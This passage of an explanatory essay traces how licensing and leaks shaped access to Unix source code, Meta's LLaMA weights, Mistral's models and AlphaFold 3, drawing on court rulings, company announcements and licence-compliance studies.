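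In March 2010 a Utah jury found for Novell in the dispute over the Unix copyrights, according to the law firm Proskauer's *Novell Prevails in Jury Trial on Ownership of UNIX Copyrights* (2010). The Tenth Circuit upheld the verdict in August 2011. Its ruling, *The SCO Group, Inc. v. Novell, Inc.* (2011), describes SCO as Novell's agent for the older licences, collecting the royalties and keeping 5 per cent. The contract also barred SCO from granting new licences for the older versions, with narrow exceptions. The ruling does not mention the 2002 letter, and nobody has tested in court whether the bar applied to versions as old as Version 6. But if Caldera neither owned the copyrights nor had Novell's authority, it may have given away another company's property. The same doubt applies to the 1998 and 2000 licences, and perhaps to the Lions book.

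Programmers disagree about how much this matters. Nickolas (2021), in *Zombified SCO comes back from the dead, brings trial back to life*, says a licence is meaningless if the company granting it did not own the copyright, and thinks this is why some BSD projects have avoided the old code. Warner Losh, a FreeBSD developer, argues in *BSD/OS* (2024) that Novell knew about the licences and did not object, so a court would probably be reluctant to let a successor complain decades later. He also recalls the preliminary finding in the Berkeley case that AT&T had probably lost its copyright in 32V. In *Current Status of AT&T/USL Licensing?* (2025), he reports that he searched the US copyright records and found entries for System V but none for Version 6, Version 7 or 32V. This only weakly supports his view, since a copyright can exist without registration.

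Losh's argument about delay seems stronger for an ordinary user, and nobody appears to have sued over the 2002 licence. Only whoever now owns Novell's rights could give a clear answer about the licence, and people who tried to get it clarified could not find the right person to ask. Novell passed through two other companies before OpenText acquired its parent in 2023, and Losh could not confirm that the Unix copyrights went with it.

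### Version 4 and the risk of loss

Caldera's list of released versions included Version 4, but in 2002 nobody seemed to have a copy. Toomey had written in 1999 that it had "apparently gone to /dev/null", the Unix device that discards anything written to it. Historians had the printed manual and fragments of neighbouring versions.

On 28 July 2025 Aleksander Maricq, a research associate at the University of Utah, found a tape labelled as Version 4 of Unix while cleaning out a storage room. Bell Labs had made it in June 1974 for Martin Newell, a computer graphics researcher who was number 19 on a list of the earliest outside users. Newell's laboratory apparently used the computer manufacturer's operating systems instead of Unix. "This tape's disuse preserved it," Thalia Archibald, a doctoral student at Utah, said in SIGGRAPH's *UNIX V4 and the Utah Teapot* (2026). Laboratories often recorded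 over tapes they no longer needed, according to the University of Utah's *Precious Computer Age relic turns up in U storage room*.

Some people have questioned whether the tape holds Version 4, because Bell Labs usually copied whatever was on its development machine that day. In *An initial analysis of the discovered Unix V4 tape*, Spinellis found that the tape's files were on average about eight months older than those of Version 5, which supports the label. He also found that much of the Version 4 code, about 52,000 lines, survived in Version 5.

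Version 4 nearly disappeared partly because the licence's secrecy terms kept the code away from libraries and hobbyists who might have saved it. It was also at risk because few places had a suitable computer in 1974 and Bell Labs did not keep a complete copy. Version 6 went to many more sites, and at least two copies survived.

Staff at the Computer History Museum in California recovered the tape's contents by recording its raw magnetic signal and decoding it with software. The 2002 licence already covered Version 4, so the finders could rely on it, whatever its flaws, when they put the files online. Thousands of people downloaded them within hours, and Archibald estimates that far more people have now run Version 4 than ever held a licence for it.

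## Meta's LLaMA: research-only weights that leaked within about a week

Version 6 Unix stayed under licence for more than 26 years. In February 2023, Meta began giving the weights of its language model LLaMA to approved researchers, but within about a week the weights had leaked and anyone could download them. Five months after announcing LLaMA, Meta offered its successor, Llama 2, to most companies for free.

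### The research-only release

Meta announced LLaMA on 24 February 2023 in four sizes, with about 7, 13, 33 and 65 billion weights. *LLaMA* (Touvron, Lavril and colleagues, 2023) reports that the 13-billion version did better on most tests than OpenAI's GPT-3, which had 175 billion, and that the largest version was competitive with the best models from Google and DeepMind. Few outsiders could afford to repeat the largest version's training, which took about 21 days on 2,048 Nvidia A100 processors. Running a finished model was much cheaper, and the 13-billion version needed only one graphics processor.

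Meta's *Introducing LLaMA* (2023) invited applications from academic researchers, people in government and civil society organisations, and industrial research laboratories. Meta approved applications case by case. A company's laboratory could therefore obtain the weights, but the company could not use them in a product. Western Electric had sold companies a more expensive Unix licence, whereas Meta offered them no commercial licence.

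Applicants accepted Meta's *LLaMA LICENSE AGREEMENT* by clicking a button. It granted free use "solely for your non-commercial research purposes", and the ban on commercial use extended to any text the model produced. The agreement also banned military and surveillance uses. A breach ended the licence automatically.

Meta's agreement did not require anyone to keep the files secret, although secrecy had been central to AT&T's university contracts. One clause allowed licensees to distribute copies for non-commercial research if they attached the licence, but another made the licence personal and non-transferable, so a researcher could reasonably have wondered whether a colleague needed to apply separately.

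Meta said it shared the weights because few researchers could study large language models closely, which slowed work on problems such as bias and false statements. The announcement did not discuss hosted access, which would not have let researchers inspect the weights. Meta said it allowed only research use in order to "maintain integrity and prevent misuse".

Meta had also used a similar arrangement in 2022, when it offered OPT-175B, its largest earlier language model, to much the same groups. It had little immediate revenue to protect because, as a spokesperson told Fortune (2023), it was not yet using LLaMA in its products.

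### From one download link to BitTorrent

The first public copy appeared on 4chan, an anonymous message board. The Verge's *Meta’s powerful AI language model has leaked online* (2023) dates it to Friday 3 March, as does CyberScoop's *Powerful Meta large language model widely available online*. Analytics India Magazine puts it at about 9:45 on Thursday evening in India, when a user called "llamanon" posted the 7- and 65-billion-parameter versions. Time zones do not explain the difference, since it was also Thursday in the United States. The leak therefore came six or seven days after the announcement.

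The user posted a torrent, a link that lets people download a large file in pieces from one another, so Meta could not stop the copying by closing one website. Somebody then proposed adding the link beside the application form on Meta's own LLaMA page on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. They suggested that a torrent would "save bandwidth".

Shawn Presser, an AI researcher who posts as shawwn, described what happened next in an interview with The Verge on 6 March. The torrent was going to take more than 16 hours to download, and Presser looked through the files that had already arrived. One contained the private download link that Meta had sent to an approved applicant. The link still worked, so Presser downloaded the weights directly from Meta and explained on Twitter how to do the same.

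Meta shut off the link within two hours. It was about 2 a.m., and Presser left a party to copy the files to a storage service that did not charge for downloads. The copy was online 90 minutes later. Presser assumed thousands of people used it but had no count.

Meta did not deny the leak. A spokesperson acknowledged to Vice that "some have tried to circumvent the approval process" but defended the release strategy as a balance between responsibility and openness (*Facebook's Powerful Large Language Model Leaks Online*). *Meta's large language model leak awakens debate over open or closed A.I.* (Guzman, 2023) reports that Meta also said it would not stop its open research practices.

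At the same time, Meta was asking websites to remove copies. On 20 March Meta (2023) sent GitHub a copyright notice about Presser's repository, or project folder. Meta asserted that most of the copies other users had made of the repository also infringed, and GitHub applied the notice to all 403 repositories in the group. Presser's repository offered a short program that downloaded the weights from elsewhere, so removing the repository made LLaMA harder to find but did not delete the weights.

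### Why one recipient was enough

Photocopies of the Lions commentary got worse with each generation, and each usually reached one more reader, whereas one person could post an identical copy of LLaMA for anyone on the internet to download.

Restricting access in this way works only if every recipient keeps to the terms. Suppose Meta had approved 1,000 people, each with a one in 1,000 chance of posting the files. If they acted independently, the chance that nobody would post them is 0.999 to the power of 1,000, or about 37 per cent. If each person's chance were one in 200, it would fall below 1 per cent. These numbers are illustrative, but they show why vetting individuals carefully may not protect a file that many people hold.

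Individual links could have deterred some people from leaking the weights, since Meta presumably knew who had received each one. Presser thought the company could easily identify the leaker by checking its list. Meta does not appear to have named or sued anyone, and finding the leaker would not have made the files private again.

### Whether Meta owned a copyright in the weights

In its notice, Meta claimed an exclusive right in LLaMA, but GitHub did not have to decide whether that right existed. Under the Digital Millennium Copyright Act, a 1998 US law, a website can avoid liability for its users' copying by promptly removing material after a notice. If the user objects, the site can restore the material unless the owner sues. No court seems to have examined Meta's claim, so the removal of 403 repositories is not evidence that copyright covers weights.

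Henderson and Lemley think copyright probably does not protect the weights, because the training process, not a person, sets the numbers. Meta could reply that its researchers made many choices that shaped the result. For example, Touvron and colleagues took 67 per cent of the training data from one large collection of web pages and 4.5 per cent from Wikipedia, and chose the model's structure and the speed of training. A photographer owns the copyright in a picture even though a camera records it, so a machine's involvement does not rule out a human author.

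The comparison with photography is not very close. A photographer can see roughly what the picture will look like, but nobody at Meta could have predicted the value of a particular weight. The researchers also made their choices to improve the model's performance, and copyright protects expression, not technical function. The argument against copyright therefore seems stronger, but it is not conclusive. A US appeals court confirmed in 2025 that a work needs a human author, but the owner of the picture in that case had named a machine as its sole creator, and developers do not describe their models that way.

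The answer may also differ between countries. Britain's 1988 copyright act included a provision for works with no human author, which gave the copyright to whoever arranged for their creation. The European Union has a separate right for people who invest substantially in a database. A developer could try to argue that either one covers model weights.

If there is no copyright in the weights, Meta's only clear claim was against the approved applicant, for breaking the agreement. Unlike AT&T, Meta required a copyright notice on every copy but no secrecy, so it depended heavily on a right that may not exist. Without a secrecy requirement, and with the files soon public, a trade secret claim would have been difficult. Meta could still send takedown notices, but these work mainly against businesses that prefer to avoid a dispute.

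### Running LLaMA at home

The four versions together took up about 235 gigabytes, according to the instructions that shawwn (2023) posted with the download program. That is two bytes per weight. The version with 7 billion weights needed about 13 gigabytes, more memory than many laptops had free.

In March 2023 the programmer Georgi Gerganov published llama.cpp, a free program that ran LLaMA on ordinary computers. It could store each weight in about four bits instead of sixteen, which made the smallest version roughly 4 gigabytes. This rounding, called quantisation, makes a model slightly less accurate but lets it fit on a much cheaper machine. Other programmers soon improved llama.cpp. Justine (2023) described a change that made it start faster by reading weights straight from the disk, and told new users to request access from Meta, although by then they could get the files without asking.

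Outsiders also fixed a problem in Meta's sample program. People on Twitter had judged LLaMA to be poor because the program gave rambling, repetitive answers. Presser changed the settings that control how the program picks each next word and added a penalty for repetition. Presser then thought the output was about as good as GPT-3's. That was one user's impression, but it agreed with the published test results.

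### Alpaca

LLaMA continued whatever text a user typed and was not good at following instructions. On 13 March 2023, researchers at Stanford University announced Alpaca, a version of LLaMA that followed instructions better. They started with 175 instructions and answers written by people, and used an OpenAI model, text-davinci-003, to generate 52,000 more examples in the same style for less than $500. They then fine-tuned the 7-billion-parameter version of LLaMA on the examples for three hours on eight rented processors, which cost less than $100.

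Alpaca combined Meta's LLaMA weights with distillation from an OpenAI model. In a small blind comparison, the Stanford group's judges preferred Alpaca's answers about as often as the OpenAI model's. The comparison showed that someone who had the weights could cheaply add much of a chatbot's usefulness, but it covered too limited a set of tasks to show that a $600 project had reproduced everything the larger model could do.

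The Stanford group probably did not need the leak to build Alpaca, since its researchers were the kind of applicants Meta had invited. The group limited the model to non-commercial use and at first did not release its weights. It later published a "weight diff", a file of the differences between Alpaca's weights and LLaMA's. Only someone who already had LLaMA could use it to reconstruct Alpaca. Ken Thompson's file of changes to Version 6 had worked in much the same way.

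### The senators' letter and evidence of harm

Some experts expected the leak to do serious damage. The Verge quoted security researcher Jeffrey Ladish, who predicted "loads of personalized spam and phishing attempts". Chris Meserole of the Brookings Institution told CyberScoop that Meta had ended up with the worst combination, a model still relatively closed to ordinary people but available to every malicious actor who looked for it.

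Two US senators, Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley, raised these worries in a 6 June letter to Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg (US Senate, 2023). They argued that Meta should have known the model would spread and had done little to stop it from answering dangerous requests. As an example, they said that OpenAI's ChatGPT refused to write a note in which the writer pretends to be someone's son and asks for money, while LLaMA wrote it. They also acknowledged that open models can help safety research and competition.

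The senators cited very little actual misuse of LLaMA. Their letter noted that people had used it to write profiles and automate conversations on Tinder, and that Stanford had taken down its public demonstration of Alpaca after it gave false and troubling answers. The Alpaca case was a fault in a research project, not an attack on anyone. The letter's more serious examples, including sexual deepfakes and malware, involved other models. The senators wrote that the full scope of possible abuse "remains to be seen".

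The lack of documented cases does not prove that criminals ignored LLaMA, because three months was a short time for harm to become visible and a fraudulent email does not show which model wrote it. But no clear evidence of the predicted flood of spam appeared in that period, and scammers could already misuse hosted models.

The senators asked Meta how many researchers it had approved, whether it had considered hosted access instead, and what it had changed since the leak. Zuckerberg declined to comment to VentureBeat but reaffirmed Meta's commitment to "an open science-based approach to AI".

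### The Llama 2 licence

Meta released Llama 2 on 18 July 2023 and allowed commercial use. People who wanted the weights still had to accept a licence and give Meta their contact details, but they no longer had to be researchers. Meta's *LLAMA 2 COMMUNITY LICENSE AGREEMENT* also allowed them to pass on copies if they included the agreement.

Under the Llama 2 licence, a company had to ask Meta for a separate licence, which Meta could refuse, if it and its affiliates had more than 700 million monthly users in the month before the release. A hospital, a bank or a start-up with a million customers could use Llama 2 for free, but Google needed Meta's permission. The threshold applied only to user numbers at the time of release, so a small company that grew past 700 million later would not have lost its rights.

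AT&T had charged companies because they were not universities, but Meta put nearly all companies in the same free tier as universities. It treated only a few very large firms differently, most of them its competitors. Another clause protected Meta from smaller competitors by forbidding anyone to use Llama 2 or its output to improve a different large language model. Many programmers objected to Meta calling the model "open source" because of these restrictions.

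Meta kept the user threshold in later licences, including those for Llama 3.2 (2024) and Llama 4 (2025).

### Did the leak cause the change?

Llama 2 may have been Meta's response to the leak. Meta had tried and failed to limit LLaMA to researchers. Hobbyists and academics then improved the model in ways that Meta could use, while companies that obeyed the licence still could not build products with it. A commercial licence would have let them do so.

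Meta gave other reasons for open release. Zuckerberg wrote in July 2023 that it lets more developers build on a model and more people find its faults, and a year later he compared Llama with Linux. Meta also mentioned more than 100,000 requests for access to the first LLaMA. Meta had an obvious motive not to credit a leak for its policy, so these statements need checking against what it did at the time.

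Some of the evidence supports Meta. On the day Meta announced LLaMA, a week before the leak, Zuckerberg wrote that the company was "committed to this open model of research". Meta began training Llama 2 in January 2023, so it had planned a successor before the leak, though it may not have chosen the licence yet. It also had a business reason for openness. The senators' letter noted that Meta's chief AI scientist, Yann LeCun, had called open models key to its commercial success. Meta earned its money mainly from advertising, so giving away a model cost it less than it would have cost a company that sold access.

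Meta's takedown notice of 20 March shows that it was still trying to enforce the old terms more than two weeks after the leak. It appears never to have offered the first LLaMA under a commercial licence. Llama 2 was a new model, so its release was unlike Caldera's decision to free old source code that others already had.

The leak may still have made the decision easier, because it showed how many people wanted the weights and no obvious disaster followed. But there is no good evidence that it caused the decision, and Meta had enough other reasons to make it.

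### Meta's models in late 2026

Meta later restricted its best models to hosted access. It announced Muse Spark on 8 April 2026, in *Introducing Muse Spark*, without releasing the weights. *Life After Llama*, an article on the education company DeepLearning.AI's site, called this a pivot away from Meta's open-weight strategy.

On 12 October Meta introduced Muse Wonder and Muse Wonder Full, which Meta's *Muse Wonder* (2026) describes as its most capable models. Customers can use them only through Meta's services. Three days later Meta released the weights of Muse Spark Open, a version of the less capable Muse Spark. Muse Ember, which Meta announced in November, is its smallest model, according to Meta's *Introducing Our Smallest, Most Efficient Model* (2026). Meta's leading model in late 2026 therefore has no downloadable weights.

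Muse Spark Open is still a large and recent model. Meta built it from Muse Spark 1.2, which it had offered as a closed product in August (Riley, 2026, *Meta releases 816B-parameter Muse Spark Open for coding and agent work*). It has 816 billion weights and uses 42 billion of them for each word or piece of a word. According to Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026), two high-end Apple desktop computers can together hold the model. Meta gave it extra safety training before release because people would run it without the protections around Meta's own services.

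The licence lets developers adapt the model or build it into their own software without paying. A company that sells access to the model as a hosted service needs a separate agreement if its gross revenue has passed $20 million in a 12-month period. This threshold is low enough to include fairly small cloud businesses, whereas the Llama 2 clause affected only very large companies. Riley also reports that the licence bans military and critical infrastructure uses.

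Meta does not apply these terms to all its models. It released Muse Glimmer, a much smaller model with 30 billion weights, under the Apache 2.0 licence. Baseten, a company that hosts models, describes that licence as allowing commercial use, modification and redistribution. For its main language models, Meta now seems to choose between keeping the weights and letting anyone download them. It has not returned to its February 2023 arrangement of approving researchers one at a time and trusting each with the files.

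## Mistral: free weights for research, paid weights for companies

From 2024 Mistral AI, a developer based in Paris, published the weights of some models for free research use, but companies had to pay for a licence to use them commercially. This is the closest AI match to AT&T's Unix fees of $150 for universities and $20,000 for companies. Meta seems never to have sold a commercial licence for the first LLaMA. Mistral had also been giving unpublished weights to a few customers to run themselves, and one of those models leaked.

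### The research licence

Mistral released early models such as Mistral 7B under the Apache 2.0 licence, which allows commercial use. In May 2024 it released Codestral, a model for writing code, under a new Non-Production License. This allowed testing, research and personal use, but not supplying the model in the course of business, even free of charge. Mistral said other companies were building "high-margin products" with its models, and that this "sometimes fails to contribute to our success, research, and independence". In a discussion titled *License* on the model-sharing website Hugging Face, the user mrfakename asked whether Mistral planned to switch to an open-source licence. A reply quoted the usage clause and advised, "Stay away from these models".

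In July 2024 Mistral released Large 2, a model with 123 billion weights, under a different contract, the Mistral AI Research License. Companies could use the model through Mistral's paid hosted service or negotiate a licence for the weights. The programmer Simon Willison (2024) pointed out that Large 2 was less open than Meta's Llama 3.1, released the day before. Mistral used the same licence for a new version of Large that November, and Mistral AI's *Model weights* also lists Ministral 8B and Pixtral Large under it.

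Mistral AI's research licence limits "Research Purposes" to personal, scientific or academic research with no direct or indirect connection to a business. Company staff may not use the model in their daily tasks, or in any test meant to lead to revenue. A doctoral student could therefore fine-tune Large 2 for a thesis, but a programmer at an insurance company could not use it to summarise claims. The definition apparently excludes company research laboratories too, since research is their staff's daily task. Meta had invited such laboratories to apply for access to LLaMA.

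The same limit covers everything made with the model. Mistral claims no ownership of the text a user generates, but the user may use it only for research. Someone who fine-tunes the model may release the new version under additional or different terms, but the research limit still applies to it.

Licensees do not have to keep the weights secret, and may give copies to others if they include the agreement and a short notice naming the licence. Mistral tried to bind every user, "regardless of the source" of their copy, by treating use of the model as acceptance of the terms, whereas AT&T had relied on signatures. A court might well hold a company to terms displayed on the page where it downloaded the weights, but Mistral would probably find it harder to bind someone who received a copy without the agreement and never saw it.

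If a user breaks the terms, Mistral may end the licence, and the user must then delete every copy. A user who sues anyone on the grounds that the model infringes the user's own rights loses the licence immediately. French law governs the agreement, and the Paris courts hear any dispute.

For any other use, a company has to ask for a separate licence, which Mistral can refuse at its "sole discretion". The research licence gives no price. AT&T had a standard commercial price by 1975 and didn't send the tape until the buyer had signed. Under Mistral's scheme, a company could download the weights first and was supposed to contact Mistral and pay for permission if it wanted to use those same weights.

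Mistral had already published its research weights, so they could hardly leak. The risk was that someone allowed to have the files would use them in a way the licence forbade. An insurance company, for example, could run Large 2 on its own machines for years without a paid licence, and Mistral would have little chance of noticing.

### The Miqu leak

A Mistral model leaked a few months before the company introduced these licences. Around 28 January 2024, a user called "Miqu Dev" posted miqu-1-70b on Hugging Face, and somebody linked to it on 4chan the same day, according to VentureBeat's *Mistral CEO confirms leak of new open source AI model*. Hugging Face's *miqu-1-70b* lists three versions of between 25.5 and 48.8 gigabytes, all quantised to make the files smaller.

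In a description preserved in Hugging Face's *miqu 70b*, the uploader called the model the "First model in the potential series" and did not say who had trained it, but gave its prompt format as "Mistral". A prompt format is the set of markers that show a model where the user's question begins and ends. Developers choose different markers, and a model generally works best with the ones used in its training, so the format was a strong clue to the model's origin. Maxime Labonne, a machine-learning scientist at JP Morgan, wondered whether the name "Miqu" stood for "MIstral QUantized". Test results in Hugging Face's *Miqu 1 70b Requant iMat*, dated 29 January, already label the files "Mistral_Medium", the name of a stronger model whose weights Mistral had not published.

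The Decoder's *Unintentional AI leak from Mistral becomes an unexpected powerhouse* reports that Miqu equalled or beat Mixtral, the best model Mistral had released openly, in most early tests, and that it came second only to OpenAI's GPT-4 in one test. Enthusiasts ran these tests quickly, but the results explain why the files spread.

Within days Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, confirmed the leak on X. He blamed "an over-enthusiastic employee of one of our early access customers" and said that the files were a quantised and watermarked version of an old model. Mistral had trained it from Meta's Llama 2 to start working quickly with a few selected customers, and had finished the main training on the day it released Mistral 7B, in September 2023. Mensch did not name the customer, and nobody else seems to have confirmed his account, but it fits the clues that users had found.

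Mensch proposed a change to the model's description, under the heading "Might consider attribution", but did not ask Hugging Face to remove the files. Meta, by contrast, had tried to get copies of LLaMA taken down. Miqu was still on Hugging Face about ten months after it appeared.

Mistral had less to lose than Meta because the leaked model was old and built on weights that Meta was already giving away. Mensch used the announcement to hint at a better model: "We've made good progress since — stay tuned!" Mistral also depended on the goodwill of programmers, many of whom were delighted with Miqu.

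A takedown would probably have failed anyway. In the Hugging Face discussion *Ethical issue(s)*, one user asked for the model to be removed out of respect for Mistral's contributions. Others answered that they would upload it again or share it as a torrent. By then someone had converted the files back to a 16-bit format, which made them easier to modify but could not restore the precision lost in rounding. Hugging Face's *miqu 1 103b GGUF* describes a larger model that a user made by stacking three overlapping blocks of Miqu's layers. The page credits Mistral for the "original (unreleased) model" and recommends the company's official models.

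### What a watermark can do

A watermark is a hidden pattern that identifies a file or its owner. Mensch did not explain how Mistral had marked Miqu. A developer could change a few thousand weights by tiny amounts, using a different pattern for each customer, or train each copy to give an odd answer to a secret question. When a copy appears online, the developer checks its watermark against a list of recipients. Bell Labs numbered its copies of the Lions books, which could have helped it trace a photocopy in the same way.

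A watermark of this kind can show which customer's copy leaked and give the developer evidence that the customer broke its contract. It cannot show which employee was responsible unless each employee had a separate copy. Mensch knew that an employee had leaked the copy, but did not say whether the watermark had helped or the customer had told him.

A watermark does not help a company recover leaked weights, locate copies or stop them from running. Every copy of a leaked file carries the same mark, so it identifies the original customer but not later downloaders. Further training or rounding may also blur the mark. Watermarks are therefore most useful before a leak, as a deterrent to people who know their copy is traceable. It is unclear whether the employee who leaked Miqu knew this.

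### From research-only to Large 4

Mistral's terms for its larger models have changed several times since Codestral.

| Model | Weights released | Licence | Who needs a separate licence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Codestral | May 2024 | Non-Production | Anyone using it in a business |
| Large 2 | July 2024 | Research | Anyone using it outside non-commercial research |
| Large 3 | December 2025 | Apache 2.0 | Nobody |
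| Large 4 | October 2026 | Ecosystem Open-Weight | Companies that sell hosted access to models |

The biggest licensing change came with Large 3. *Introducing Mistral 3* (2025) describes the 675-billion-weight model as Mistral AI's most capable to date. The company released it and three smaller models under Apache 2.0. A bank that would have had to negotiate a licence for Large 2 could now build a product on a better model without asking for permission.

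Mistral did not apply such generous terms to everything. Mistral AI's *Modified MIT License* (2025) is based on the MIT licence, a permissive licence common in software, but withholds all rights from any company with worldwide revenue above $20 million a month. According to ConductAtlas' *Provision record* (2026), Mistral also used a modified MIT licence for Medium 3.5. A revenue limit lets small companies use the weights commercially for free, whereas the research licence did not distinguish between companies by size.

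On 6 October 2026 Mistral released a preview of Large 4, a model with about a trillion weights, as a hosted service. Franzen (2026), in *Mistral debuts Large 4 ‘Le Chonk’, a 1-trillion parameter text output model*, reported that Mistral would hold back the weights for about three weeks while developers, cybersecurity leaders and government authorities tested the model. Mistral published the weights on 29 October, two days later than planned, after further training that improved the model's programming.

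*Mistral Large 4* (Cornelißen, 2026) describes the Mistral Ecosystem Open-Weight License as an adapted MIT licence that lets people use, modify, train and redistribute Large 4, commercially or not. But companies that run a "Model as a Service" business, directly or through an affiliate, need a separate licence from Mistral for any commercial use of the model, however small they are. Cornelißen contrasts this with the licence for Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot, which requires a separate agreement only once group revenue reaches $20 million.

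Under Mistral's definition, a company provides a model as a service if outsiders reach it over a network and have meaningful control over its inputs, settings or training data. A law firm can run Large 4 internally, and a software company can build it into a feature that sorts invoices. A cloud company that lets customers send the model whatever they like has to negotiate with Mistral. Cornelißen notes that the boundary is vague for products between these cases, such as a writing program that lets customers type almost any request.

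Mistral still has a paid tier, but it now charges companies that sell access to the model instead of charging for commercial use in general. The size of Large 4 may explain the change. The standard version needs eight Nvidia B300 processors, so many organisations will pay someone else to run it, and Mistral sells that service itself. Competition may also have played a part. On 29 October, Large 4 scored 26 on the testing firm Artificial Analysis's general index, behind two Chinese open-weight models that scored 32 each. Few companies would pay for a licence to build on Large 4 if they could use a better model for free.

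Publishing the weights also limits what Mistral can correct. The company said it had noticed during the preview that Large 4 could make other people's computer systems easier to attack, and planned to strengthen the safeguards over the following months. Cornelißen points out that people running their own copies will get those improvements only if they install a new version.

### Whether licence limits survive reuse

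Restrictions on published weights work only if users know about and obey them. Researchers cannot easily see what companies do in private, but they can check what happens to licences in public projects. *From Hugging Face to GitHub* (Jewitt, Li and colleagues, 2025) studied "license drift", the loss of licence conditions as people build on one another's work.

The group collected records of 364,917 datasets and 1,627,519 models from Hugging Face up to 22 April 2025. It then took the 9,112 models with more than 20 "likes" and searched GitHub for Python programs that named them. To exclude programs that only mentioned a model in a comment, it checked that the code loaded the model. This left 136,375 projects using 6,999 models. The group used a scanning program to identify the licences in each project's files, then applied a set of rules to determine whether they were compatible with the licence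 declared for the model.

Of 362,424 links between a model and a project, 128,568 (35.5 per cent) broke the rules. In 85 per cent of these violations, the model had a licence written for machine learning, often with limits on use, while the project had an ordinary permissive licence. Only 0.4 per cent of projects that used such models kept the same kind of licence terms, compared with 6.7 per cent of projects that used models with non-commercial licences.

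The 35.5 per cent figure depends heavily on the compatibility rules used. Under two other sets of rules, only 1.1 and 3.2 per cent of links were violations. Jewitt and colleagues reply that those rules do not cover the terms peculiar to AI licences, which is a fair point. But their higher figure relies on a requirement to include the model's licence terms with the application. Many applications just download the model from Hugging Face when someone runs them. Their programmers could reasonably argue that they are not distributing the model and so need not include its licence. A permissive licence on the application also does not show that anyone used the model commercially.

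The study is therefore better evidence that restrictions go unnoticed than that people deliberately break them. That is still a problem for a scheme like Mistral's, because a company that adopts a project labelled "MIT" may never learn that the model it loads is for research only. Carelessness probably explains much of the drift, since according to the study 86.4 per cent of the violations could have been fixed by choosing a different licence for the project.

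The same thing happens when people modify models. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (2025), a study of about two million models on Hugging Face, compared models' licences with those of versions derived from them. People who changed the licence on a version of Google's Gemma, whose licence bans certain uses, most often chose Apache 2.0 or MIT, which don't contain those bans. The study concludes that pressure towards openness outweighs developers' fear of legal action.

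Even light licence conditions often go unmet. Permissive licences require little more than keeping the licence text and the copyright notice. *Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain* (Jewitt, Rajbahadur and colleagues, 2026) checked 4,077 models labelled with such licences and found that 95.8 per cent lacked the full licence text. Among applications using models that did come with complete documents, only 5.75 per cent kept the model's notice. Yet 74.2 per cent of the applications had complete licence documents for their own code, so most of these programmers knew how to license software but had not done the same for models.

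All of these figures come from public projects, many of them by hobbyists and academics. The companies Mistral wanted as paying customers work mostly in private. A large company with its own lawyers has more to lose from breaching a licence than a hobbyist does, and may comply much more often.

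## AlphaFold 3: weights for academics only

Mistral let anyone download its research weights and asked companies to pay before using them. Google DeepMind was stricter with AlphaFold 3, a model that predicts the structure of biological molecules. It gives the weights only to approved applicants at non-commercial organisations and reserves commercial use for a sister company. Even so, a start-up released a substitute two months before Google DeepMind first gave academics the official weights.

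### What AlphaFold 3 predicts

A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a three-dimensional shape, and the shape largely determines what the protein does. Finding the shape by experiment can take months or years, because researchers usually have to grow crystals of the protein and analyse how the crystals scatter X-rays. AlphaFold 2, announced in 2020, predicts the shape from the order of the amino acids, which is easy to determine.

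AlphaFold 3 also covers the molecules that proteins interact with, including DNA, RNA and potential drugs. A user enters the protein's sequence and a description of the other molecule, and the model returns a position for every atom and an estimate of its own accuracy. Many drugs are small molecules that work by fitting into a pocket in a protein. A company with 500 candidate compounds could use the model to predict how each would sit in the pocket, then make and test only the most promising.

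Demis Hassabis, who runs both Google DeepMind and its drug-discovery sister company Isomorphic Labs, called these predictions "incredibly important for drug discovery" (Fortune, 2024). Isomorphic has deals with Johnson & Johnson, Eli Lilly and Novartis that could be worth billions of pounds, according to Scientific American's *‘An AlphaFold 4’—scientists marvel at DeepMind drug spin-off’s exclusive new AI*.

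The main test for drug-like molecules is PoseBusters, a set of 428 protein structures with small molecules attached. A prediction succeeds if the small molecule's atoms are, on average, less than two ångströms (two ten-billionths of a metre) from their measured positions. AlphaFold 3 succeeded on about three-quarters of them. Abramson, Adler and colleagues (2024), in *Accurate structure prediction of biomolecular interactions with AlphaFold 3*, reported that the model greatly outperformed older programs, even though those programs received information from the solved structures. But in 4.4 per cent of cases it got the handedness of a molecule wrong, like confusing a left glove with a right one.

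A good structure is also an early step in making a drug. The medicinal chemist Derek Lowe, quoted by the biotechnology magazine GEN, pointed out that a structure does not show whether a compound will pass toxicity tests or survive metabolism in the liver.

### The public server and the protest

Google DeepMind and Isomorphic published the AlphaFold 3 paper in *Nature* on 8 May 2024. They described the method in detail, with pseudocode (an outline of each algorithm for human readers), but released neither a working program nor the weights. Outsiders could use the model through a free web server, for non-commercial use only and at first for ten predictions a day. They had to choose small molecules from a fixed list, so they could not test a newly designed drug on the server. Isomorphic had full access and could use the model commercially.

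Many scientists were angry because *Nature* normally expects authors to make their code available. On 14 May, ten researchers, including Wankowicz and Beltrao, sent the editors an open letter, *AlphaFold3 Transparency and Reproducibility*, which more than 1,000 people had signed by the end of the month. The letter argued that the server's limits made the paper's broad claims impossible to check. The researchers accepted that companies could profit from their inventions but objected to one using a scientific journal to advertise a model that others could not test.

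Roland Dunbrack, one of the ten, had reviewed the paper for *Nature* and repeatedly asked for the code without getting it. He told the editors that publishing without it would be a mistake. He says they did not let him see the revised version before it appeared.

*Nature*'s editor-in-chief, Magdalena Skipper, replied that the journal allows exceptions and weighs factors such as "the potential implications for biosecurity", according to Retraction Watch's *Nature earns ire over lack of code availability* (2024). An editorial then defended the decision on different grounds, saying that private companies fund most research and that journals should encourage them to submit their work for review.

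Biosecurity was probably not the main reason for withholding the code. A commentary published by the American Society for Biochemistry and Molecular Biology noted that Google DeepMind had never explicitly cited it as a reason. John Jumper, a senior author of the paper, reportedly said that the company had consulted more than 50 experts and concluded that the benefits far outweighed the added risk. Pushmeet Kohli, the company's head of AI for science, gave a commercial reason, telling *Nature* that it had to balance access for scientists against Isomorphic's drug discovery, according to Understanding AI's *An unlikely ally for open-source protein-folding models*.

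Google DeepMind changed its position within about eight days of publication, after the letter had collected more than 500 signatures. It doubled the daily limit to 20 and promised to release the model, including its weights, for academic use within six months. SCO had taken eight months to answer a petition of similar size about two-decade-old Unix code. Google DeepMind had more reason to hurry because its scientists depended on the good opinion of the people complaining.

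### The terms for the weights

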